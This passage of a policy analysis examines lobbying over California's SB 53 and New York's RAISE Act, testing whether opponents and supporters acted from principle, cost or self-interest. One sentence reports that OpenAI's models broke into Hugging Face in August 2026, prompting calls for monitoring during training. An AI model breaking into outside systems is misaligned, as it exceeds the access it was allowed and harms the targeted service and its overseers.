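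Their other demands concerned enforcement. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, wanted the state to pursue only material failures, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach. They also wanted flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The bill already made $1 million the maximum fine, based the amount on the severity of the violation, and let a company amend an incident report if it learned more.

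The 60-day period would have mattered most for incident reports. Without an exception for them, a company that missed the 15-day deadline could have waited for the state to notice and then filed its report without paying a penalty.

### Whether to cover small developers

The associations' demand to cover small developers conflicts with Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech argument, which holds that small developers are the ones regulation harms. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups", as Project Liberty reported. Lawmakers had also just moved in the opposite direction by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, one of the changes they made to answer opponents. No amendment could have satisfied both McCune and the three associations, so it is hard to say what "the industry" would have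 accepted.

However, exempting startups does not fully answer the Little Tech argument. Many startups build on the large developers' models, so a rule that makes those models more expensive or less open affects them too. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, made this argument about SB 1047. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), Engine expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty as well, but far less than SB 1047 would have. This is close to what the cost view predicts, since Engine's criticism became milder as the burden shrank.

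### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, asked Newsom to treat frontier developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane did not name SB 53. OpenAI would have met the proposed test almost immediately, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code and had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for national security risks.

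Lehane argued that California's rules would duplicate existing ones. He said federal bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them. Unlike the business associations, he wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could bear more easily.

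Lehane's proposal had a sensible aim, avoiding duplicate paperwork, but a company would have qualified by signing an agreement, whatever it did afterwards. According to Transformer, the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. The proposal could therefore have removed the public disclosure that was SB 53's main purpose. The federal route was even looser, because Lehane did not say what an agreement had to contain. SB 53's allowance for equivalent federal reporting rules is a much narrower version of the idea.

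Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, doubted that the company wanted governments to harmonize their rules. He pointed out that it had never published a coherent set of principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". He could not know the company's motive, but its preference for federal rules was not new. OpenAI (2024) had already supported federal regulation when it opposed SB 1047. The letter is therefore better evidence that OpenAI objected to state rules than that it objected to the cost of disclosure.

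### Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53

Of the large developers, Anthropic fits the cost and drafting view best. It had given SB 1047 cautious support and was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In its September 8 endorsement, Anthropic (2025) welcomed SB 53's reliance on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Congress to agree on one.

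Anthropic's other main reason was that the bill would formalize what it and other large developers already did. Anthropic published detailed system cards and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which described how it evaluated and reduced risks as its models improved. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. The main effect of a disclosure law on such companies is that they can no longer drop these practices. Anthropic considered that a benefit, because developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

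Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's endorsement, because a company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed.

In its endorsement, Anthropic also called for rules requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. A company that wanted only the lightest possible burden would not have asked for either.

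OpenAI later changed its position. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that by OpenAI's own account such safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request is consistent with a concern about cost, because a company that has already paid for a safeguard loses little when the law requires it. But it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept an expensive duty it had not already taken on.

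### Critics of SB 1047 who accepted SB 53

Independent critics are a better test because they do not have to pay for compliance. Dean Ball's main objection to SB 1047, published in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* in April 2024, was that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". He argued that nobody can easily promise that a general-purpose tool will never be used for a bad purpose. The final bill required reasonable care instead of a guarantee.

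Ball judged SB 53 very differently. In August 2025, he wrote that its drafters had "shown respect for technical reality" and some restraint, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. He doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies, but told Transformer that this did not mean the bill wasn't worth doing.

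He gave his reasons most fully in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law published after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote that there was enough evidence that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks and misuse synthetic biology to justify modest action, but that detailed government rules on how to reduce those risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He therefore thought the best option was to require developers to evaluate and reduce the risks themselves and tell the public how they do so. He argued that large developers could manage this easily because most already wrote such documents.

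Ball changed his verdict because the bill had changed, and his principles stayed much the same. On a 2024 Lawfare podcast about SB 1047, he had called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry". His case shows that someone could sincerely oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 without contradiction. But he offered disclosure as part of a bargain. His federal proposal would also bar states for three years from passing new laws in several areas, including disclosure requirements for AI developers, and he described transparency as a modest concession in return.

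The free-market Reason Foundation reached a similar verdict, but its approval did not depend on such a bargain. The foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called SB 1047 "heavy-handed" and SB 53 a better first step, because disclosure leaves room for experiment and produces information that lawmakers can use. It shared some of the business associations' complaints. It objected that developers would have to file regular summaries even when nothing had changed, and that these might become a formality. It also warned that a fixed computing threshold would miss powerful models as training became more efficient. It still found the law acceptable and treated these as faults to correct.

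Fei-Fei Li's support was more qualified. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) published a statement in which Li and the other two leaders of the working group said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The bill drew on their recommendations, and they approved of its direction without endorsing every provision.

### Bargaining or weakening

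A group that would accept a better law and a group that wants the weakest possible law can propose the same amendments. A group's intentions are easier to judge from what the law would still require with those amendments and from what the group does if legislators adopt some of them.

The associations' demands would have left most of SB 53's public disclosures in place, whereas OpenAI's proposal threatened them. Under the associations' demands, large developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and more companies might have had to do so. The demands would have done more to weaken enforcement. Lawmakers had already removed the audits, and Transformer noted that without them, catching a company in breach of its own framework would depend almost entirely on insiders. Weaker protection for those insiders and 60 days to correct any breach the state discovered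 would have made it much safer for a company to ignore the law.

The associations kept objecting after lawmakers made concessions, which somewhat weakens the case that the dispute was about cost. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the associations still called it excessive. Lawmakers also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries, and the associations objected to the summaries. Their letter discusses the text as amended on September 5, so they had seen the latest concessions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

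Calvin was not neutral, and some of the associations' demands were not new. They had asked for more flexible incident deadlines in a letter of July 12, and they described the 60-day correction period as a position they had stated before. Lawmakers had granted neither. A lobbyist who has won half of what a client wanted has good reason to keep asking for the rest, and a group that drops its opposition early loses leverage. Still, the associations never said they would accept SB 53 with fewer changes than they had listed, and KQED counted the Chamber and TechNet among the bill's opponents on the day Newsom signed it.

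The cost and drafting view explains Andreessen Horowitz's opposition least well. McCune complained about the burden on startups, but he told Reuters that the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent it set for states to lead in governing a national market, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. A lower fine or a longer deadline would not have resolved that objection.

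## The charge of self-interest, and what each view predicts

Each side has accused the other of disguising a business interest as concern for the public. The RAISE Act's sponsors said opponents would resist any rules a state could enforce, because such rules threatened their profits or their freedom to act as they liked. Some opponents said large developers backed such laws to burden their rivals.

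### The sponsors' charge

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Gounardes said that "big tech oligarchs" were content to "put their profits ahead of our safety", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Bores has emphasized power more. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quoted him on his opponents' "quest for unbridled control" over workers, children and the environment. Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, wrote that AI companies were investing in politics so that nobody could hold them accountable.

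His most specific complaint is about the negotiations over the text. He said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second that December, and got marked-up changes back each time. After more comments, he amended the published bill in May and June 2025. But he told Transformer that some "venture capital groups in California" had decided not to exchange "real red lines" (proposed changes to the wording) and had then become some of the most vocal groups paying to defeat the bill. He compared their tactics to those of Big Tobacco and Big Oil. In his view, they had lost the debate on substance and wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

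Bores did not name the groups in that interview. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backed, hired lobbyists and bought advertisements against the bill. The network did not answer Transformer's requests for comment, so the account of the negotiations is one-sided.

Even if opponents did refuse to negotiate, that is weak evidence of greed. An investor who believes that states should not regulate AI development at all has no alternative wording to offer. Bores gave much the same explanation when he told Tech Brew that he had always expected some opponents to be "ideologically opposed to any regulation whatsoever". He also said that some venture capital firms and New York startups supported the bill, so a financial stake in AI did not determine which side an investor took. Gounardes told Transformer that the motive might be "willful ignorance" or something "more nefarious",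 and that the consequences were the same.

Investors had a plausible financial reason to oppose the June 2025 version. Its threshold depended on computing costs, not revenue, so it could cover a startup that trains very large models before it has anything to sell. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence as an example. The final version used a revenue threshold, which gave investors worried only about such startups much less reason to oppose it.

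The sponsors also accused opponents of dishonesty. In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code for AI, Gounardes and Bores issued a joint statement, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025). They wrote that the claim that such safeguards were impossible or bad for business "was always a lie". The signatures are good evidence that large developers could do this kind of work, but weak evidence that opponents lied, because a second set of rules still adds cost and OpenAI had cited the same code as a reason for California not to impose separate duties. The signatures also provide no evidence about investors, who do not develop models and had no code to sign.

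The opponents answered with an accusation about Bores's own motives. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future, told Weigel that Bores was acting on behalf of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who fear catastrophe from AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's stated case against state laws was that a patchwork of uninformed rules would slow American progress and help China, according to TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025).

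### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Supporters of AI regulation were also accused of self-interest, before either law existed. Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to Prohibition in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered. He said devout Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it immoral, while bootleggers stood to get rich from the ban. On this theory, people who sincerely fear AI give cover to companies that would profit from rules on it.

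David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge against Anthropic. On October 13, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder and policy head, Jack Clark, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

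Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard define regulatory capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests (The Regulatory Review, *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, 2016). In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which eliminates competition from startups and openly released models. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan made a related accusation against AI safety groups, saying they were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

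The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 applied only to the very largest companies, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million and "proposed an early version of it". He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He repeated Anthropic's preference for a federal standard, but said it had opposed a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws because Congress would have blocked those laws without replacing them.

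The exemption is Amodei's best evidence, since a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. But like the business associations, he overstated how completely SB 53 exempts smaller developers. Anthropic was also concerned about its reputation. When it endorsed the bill, Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

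His reply does not address Anthropic's larger rivals. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 cost it less than it would cost a large competitor starting from nothing. That version of the charge would be more plausible, but Anthropic's main rivals had similar practices, so the law would have put them at little disadvantage. A company that has only just passed the revenue threshold might be at a greater disadvantage. By August 2026 Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion, 130 times the threshold, so it could spread the cost of the same documents over far more business.

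Observers have also disagreed about Anthropic's sincerity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but he is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, so he was no more neutral than Sacks.

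Sacks and Amodei argued about this again in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. After an investor criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote on X that the company tried hard to design proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks then warned against a "DMV for AI", an agency that would make models wait in long queues for approval. That warning doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law requires developers to get approval for a model.

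### Whether paperwork favors large firms

Sacks's charge depends partly on the general claim that large companies can absorb procedural costs more easily than small ones. Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, make this case by pointing out that large companies may have hundreds of lawyers, while a startup often has no general counsel. They quote Jennifer Pahlka's remark in *Recoding America* that "paperwork favors the powerful", and the legal scholar Daphne Keller's view that process rules help companies with large teams and expensive existing tools. They also cite a study that found that after Europe's privacy law passed, profits fell 12 percent at small companies and less than 5 percent at large ones.

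This is good evidence about laws that apply to companies of all sizes, as Europe's privacy law mostly does, but much weaker evidence about SB 53, which places its most expensive duties only on companies above the revenue threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a captured state law could protect large local companies from challengers in other states. SB 53 doesn't fit that pattern well either, since most of the companies with the heaviest duties have their headquarters in California.

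The claim gets stronger as more states pass laws. Sacks said in December 2025 that 50 states "running in 50 different directions" would be hard on small companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). If other states copied SB 53's thresholds, most startups would still be exempt from the main duties, but he would be right about states that set lower thresholds.

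Even a rule that favors large companies may be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

### What would count as proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. It compares the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder. The quarrel gives the police a reason to investigate the son but not to convict him.

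Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between a law and a company's wishes does not show whose interests the law serves, because the public and the company may want the same thing. One of their examples is close to the dispute over SB 53. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large companies had stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they now valued the rule because its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American policy, or broad public support could also explain why nobody was pressing for change. Similarly, a developer that already publishes its safety framework might support SB 53 to hurt its rivals or because it thinks the law is good.

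To prove capture, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic changed the law in a way that hurt its competitors more than itself and left the public worse off. Amodei admits that Anthropic influenced the text, but the change he describes helped smaller companies. In the posts that Pietsch quotes, Sacks does not name any provision that hurt them.

The sponsors' charge is about motive, so private documents could do much to prove it. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law creating a federal railroad commission, because the railroads could make use of the commission. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected, not how the commission behaved. The letter is still excellent evidence of Olney's motive, and nobody has produced a comparable one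 from an opponent of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Without such documents, the best evidence of self-interest would be conduct that an opponent's stated reasons cannot explain. For example, if a group objected only to conflicting state laws but then fought a single federal law with the same duties, its stated objection would not explain its opposition. Spending alone does not show self-interest, because people also spend money on causes they believe in. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favoring regulation, one of them backed by Anthropic, spent heavily to support Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress.

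### Whether the motive matters

A selfish motive would not make an argument wrong. Technology lobbyists argued for uniform state laws, and so won changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). That argument suited their clients, but Bores partly agrees with it. He told Tech Brew that it would not be good to have 50 different state rules forever, although he wants states to experiment until Congress acts.

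Motive matters more when lawmakers have to take someone's word. They can compare New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days themselves, but only a developer knows what compliance costs it or which details of its security would help a thief. Some skepticism is reasonable when the company would gain from exaggerating. The same applies to Anthropic's warnings about risks that it has seen only in its own unreleased models.

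### Four views and four observations

The table below shows what four views predict opponents would do. It uses the sponsors' version of self-interest, in which opponents resist any rule that a government can enforce. A company that merely weighs what a law would cost it should behave as the cost view predicts. The table omits Sacks's charge because it is about supporters of the laws. If he is right, Anthropic should lose interest in new duties that would cost it more than they cost its rivals.

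Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, so only its spending after the final text became law in March 2026 fully tests the third prediction. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to regulate AI and override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft is a fair test of the fourth prediction only to the extent that its duties match those of the state laws.

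Principle and self-interest predict nearly the same conduct, and many investors may have both motives. What an opponent asks for can sometimes show which motive is at work. A principled opponent should also resist rules that would not affect its own business or would even help it, while a self-interested one should focus on penalties and whistleblower protections and not object to disclosure rules that nobody can enforce.

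| Observation | Principle | Cost | Objection to state rules | Self-interest | Views that predict the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior as SB 53 was narrowed | Keeps opposing the bill | Softens or drops its opposition | Keeps opposing the bill and asks for federal rules instead | Keeps opposing the bill as long as the state can enforce it | Principle, objection to state rules and self-interest: opposition continues |
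| Behavior after the RAISE Act was rewritten | Keeps opposing the law | Stops, except over costly differences from SB 53 | Complains less about conflicting rules but still wants Congress to override the law | Keeps opposing the law, especially the new office's power to add rules | Principle and self-interest: opposition to the law itself continues |
| Election spending once the laws were settled | Spends against candidates who want AI rules at any level of government | Spends little, because the remaining burden is small | Spends to elect members of Congress who would override state laws | Spends against candidates who want enforceable rules, partly to deter others | Principle and self-interest: spending against supporters of regulation |
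| Response to equivalent federal rules | Opposes them | Accepts them if they cost no more than the state rules | Supports them if they replace the state rules | Opposes them and prefers a moratorium with no duties attached | Principle and self-interest: opposition. Cost and objection to state rules: acceptance |

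## California: how positions moved as SB 53 was narrowed

Opponents of SB 53 softened somewhat when lawmakers cut its requirements in September 2025, as we would expect if they mainly disliked its cost. But lawmakers had added several of those requirements only that July, and some of the objections on file in September still described an older text. The official lists of supporters and opponents are therefore weaker evidence of the cuts' effect than they seem.

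### Heavier in July, lighter in September

SB 53 gained its transparency requirements on July 8. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes that text and the changes Wiener agreed to. The July 8 text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. It included a fine but did not set the amount.

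In committee, Wiener accepted annual independent audits, which would start in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Committee staff argued for the audits because the governor's working group had recommended outside assessment. Wiener also accepted a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups. Anthropic had used the same figure in its transparency proposal earlier that month.

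Lawmakers reversed much of this on September 5. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes and describes them as a response to opponents' concerns.

| Provision | July 8 text | After the July 16 hearing | September 5 text, which became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
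| Revenue at which the fullest duties begin | No threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
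| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |

The removal of contractors matters because companies often hire outside specialists to attack a model and look for weaknesses before release. The staff pointed out that the law would no longer protect these specialists if they reported a danger.

The final September text also omits two proposed disclosure duties. The July text would have required a developer whose model posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for releasing the model anyway. Wiener had also agreed that developers should disclose whether they could shut a model down completely.

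A few changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which would have had no duties under the version agreed in July, had to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. The July version required developers to write and implement a safety protocol, and the September version added a requirement that large developers comply with theirs.

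Opponents had asked for many of the cuts. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the Attorney General's unchecked power to redefine who was covered. They also wanted the bill to let developers use their existing model cards instead of writing a new kind of report, and to make them liable only for intentional false statements. Lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power and granted most of the model card request. They also added an exception for reasonable false statements made in good faith, a narrower protection than the associations wanted. Lawmakers cut protections for contractors more than the associations had asked. The July letter objected only to classing contractors as employees, and suggested a separate term that would have protected both groups.

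The audits are a different case, because removing them in September only returned the bill to its July 8 position on audits. A group that already opposed the July 8 text had no reason to count this as progress, so its continued opposition is weak evidence of whether it cared about cost. Its response to the cuts in whistleblower protection and public disclosure is better evidence, because those provisions had been in the July 8 text.

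### A longer list of opponents

By July, two groups had registered outright opposition: the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four others were opposed unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers.

By September the list of opponents had grown from six groups to nine. The Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined the two outright opponents, and the same four groups were still opposed unless the bill was amended. The list of supporters had grown from 40 entries to 56, although both totals count Encode three times under slightly different names. One of the new supporters was Anthropic, the only large AI developer on either side.

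The July additions probably explain part of the growth in the list of opponents, so the longer list for a lighter bill is weaker evidence against the cost view than it looks. On August 12 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to veto five AI bills, including SB 53, if they reached him "in their current form". Its most specific complaint about SB 53 concerned the audits, which it said showed that the bill had "moved in the wrong direction". Lawmakers removed the audits less than four weeks later, but the association was still on the list of opponents.

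It may simply not have updated its position. The committee's staff had warned that this might happen, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September 12, includes outdated letters from both sides. It presents a letter from the Chamber of Progress as the case against the bill, but in that letter the group objects to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in neither the July 8 text nor the September one. The same passage had appeared in the Assembly's July analysis. In their letter, supporters praise the Attorney General's power to redefine large developers, which lawmakers had just removed.

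The Senate's list of opponents, which its staff verified on September 9, contains eight groups and omits the Chamber of Progress. Both lists are therefore better evidence of who opposed SB 53 over the summer than of who opposed the text that became law.

An up-to-date list of opponents might still have included the Consumer Technology Association. It told Newsom that "fundamentally" a regulation of this breadth should be a federal matter, and removing the audits did not address that objection.

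Opposition in the legislature also grew over the year. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, when the bill was still about whistleblowers and public computing power. The Assembly passed the September text by 45 votes to 7, according to the Senate analysis, and the Senate then approved it by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had supported the earlier bill. Adding transparency duties, even in their lightest form, lost the bill some support.

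### The same actors on both bills

The companies had been much more vocal about SB 1047 in 2024. According to The Markup (2024), Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Y Combinator signed a letter against it with more than 130 founders. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Meta wrote that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the openly released models that startups rely on. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. Ghaffary (2024) found that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it.

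None of these companies appears on the September list for SB 53. The table compares the main actors' positions on the two bills. A blank cell means that no public statement was found, though the company or group may have made one.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before Newsom signed it | SB 53 after he signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it | Called it a "strong framework" |
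| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead of separate state duties | Welcomed a path to harmonization with federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed it | | Called it "a positive step" |
| Google | Opposed it | | |
| Microsoft | | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | | Praised some provisions but objected to regulating development and to states taking the lead |
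| Y Combinator | Opposed it | | |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed it and asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | |
| TechNet | Opposed it and asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | |
| CCIA | Opposed it and asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto | "Remains concerned" |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed it and asked for a veto | Opposed it and asked for a veto | |
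| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Opposed it and asked for a veto | Opposed it | Hoped to prevent "undue burdens" from new laws |
| Consumer Technology Association | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto of the August text | |

Google and Y Combinator had both campaigned against SB 1047, so the blanks for them are some evidence that they did not consider SB 53 a serious threat. If they had, they would probably have opposed it publicly. But they could also have lobbied in private or let a trade association speak for them, so their silence does not show that they accepted the bill.

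### Reactions to the signing

The large developers reacted mildly. OpenAI was "pleased" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta welcomed the law just as briefly. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), citing Politico, reports that neither company had openly championed the bill.

OpenAI was probably referring to the provision that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. The Assembly's July analysis does not describe it, so lawmakers seem to have added it later in the summer. OpenAI had asked for a similar but much broader provision in its August letter to Newsom, though the timing does not show that the letter caused the change. OpenAI therefore appears to have praised the part of the law closest to what it had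 wanted, rather than the disclosure duties.

Anthropic was more supportive, and Jack Clark told KQED that the company was proud to have worked with Wiener on practical safeguards. He also called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", which is close to what many opponents argued.

Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz conceded that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" that took account of startups. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would slow innovation and entrench the largest companies. He wanted the federal government to lead, and said recent talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard were encouraging.

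McCune gave credit for the startup provisions, which slightly supports the cost view because it shows that the firm noticed when lawmakers reduced the burden on the companies it invests in. But the firm still did not support the bill.

The American Innovators Network, which the firm backed, took a similar position. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, said the group shared the bill's aim of making AI more transparent, but she worried that regulating AI "at the model level" would lead to 50 different sets of state rules and hurt small companies. She did not object to any particular disclosure, deadline or fine.

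Some trade associations went further. Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress "railed against the measure" and urged Newsom to veto it. For CCIA, this was a harder position than the one on the September list, but it is weaker evidence that the group's opposition had hardened than it may seem. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the text could no longer be negotiated, and a group that had not got all its amendments could only ask for a veto or give up.

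CCIA soon moderated its tone. On October 13, CCIA (2025) said it "remains concerned" about the cumulative effect of SB 53 and another AI law, but it put more effort into two other technology bills that Newsom could still veto. Ahmad Thomas, chief executive of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, did not criticize SB 53 directly in the statement KQED published, but promised to work with state leaders so that new laws would not place "undue burdens" on innovative companies.

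### Companies that welcomed a law their associations fought

Lima-Strong noted that some of the companies that welcomed SB 53 are members of CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. Meta is the clearest example. The Verge's report on the veto of SB 1047 described the Chamber of Progress as a coalition representing Amazon, Meta and Google. If Meta was still a member a year later, it was helping to fund a group that asked Newsom to veto SB 53, which Meta then called a positive step.

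A trade association speaks for many companies and may take a position that some of them dislike. In their July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet included a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warned lawmakers against giving some companies a competitive advantage. This suggests that their members disagreed.

The less flattering explanation is that companies leave unpopular lobbying to their associations and keep their own statements friendly. They can then get credit for supporting safety and still benefit if the association wins. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right for Meta, whose only known statement came after Newsom signed SB 53.

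Reporters also disagreed about how Meta had behaved. Government Technology called Meta and OpenAI "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill" and noted that technology companies had put millions of dollars into super PACs. KQED wrote that other AI developers besides Anthropic "got behind Wiener's effort" this time. Both descriptions go too far. Government Technology cited OpenAI's letter but no statement from Meta against SB 53, and companies can fund friendly candidates for many reasons besides defeating one bill. KQED relied on a single sentence that Meta issued after the fight was over.

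The safest reading is that Meta, which had campaigned against SB 1047 under its own name, did not do so against SB 53. It may have wanted to avoid blame or may have stopped worrying about the bill.

### How much opposition was left

The number of organized opponents fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. Twenty-one organizations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in two joint letters. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent one with 13 other groups, and NetChoice (2024) and seven others signed the second. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both. Only six of the 21 were on the September 2025 list of SB 53's opponents. The National Venture Capital Association, the Bay Area Council, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute were among the 15 not listed.

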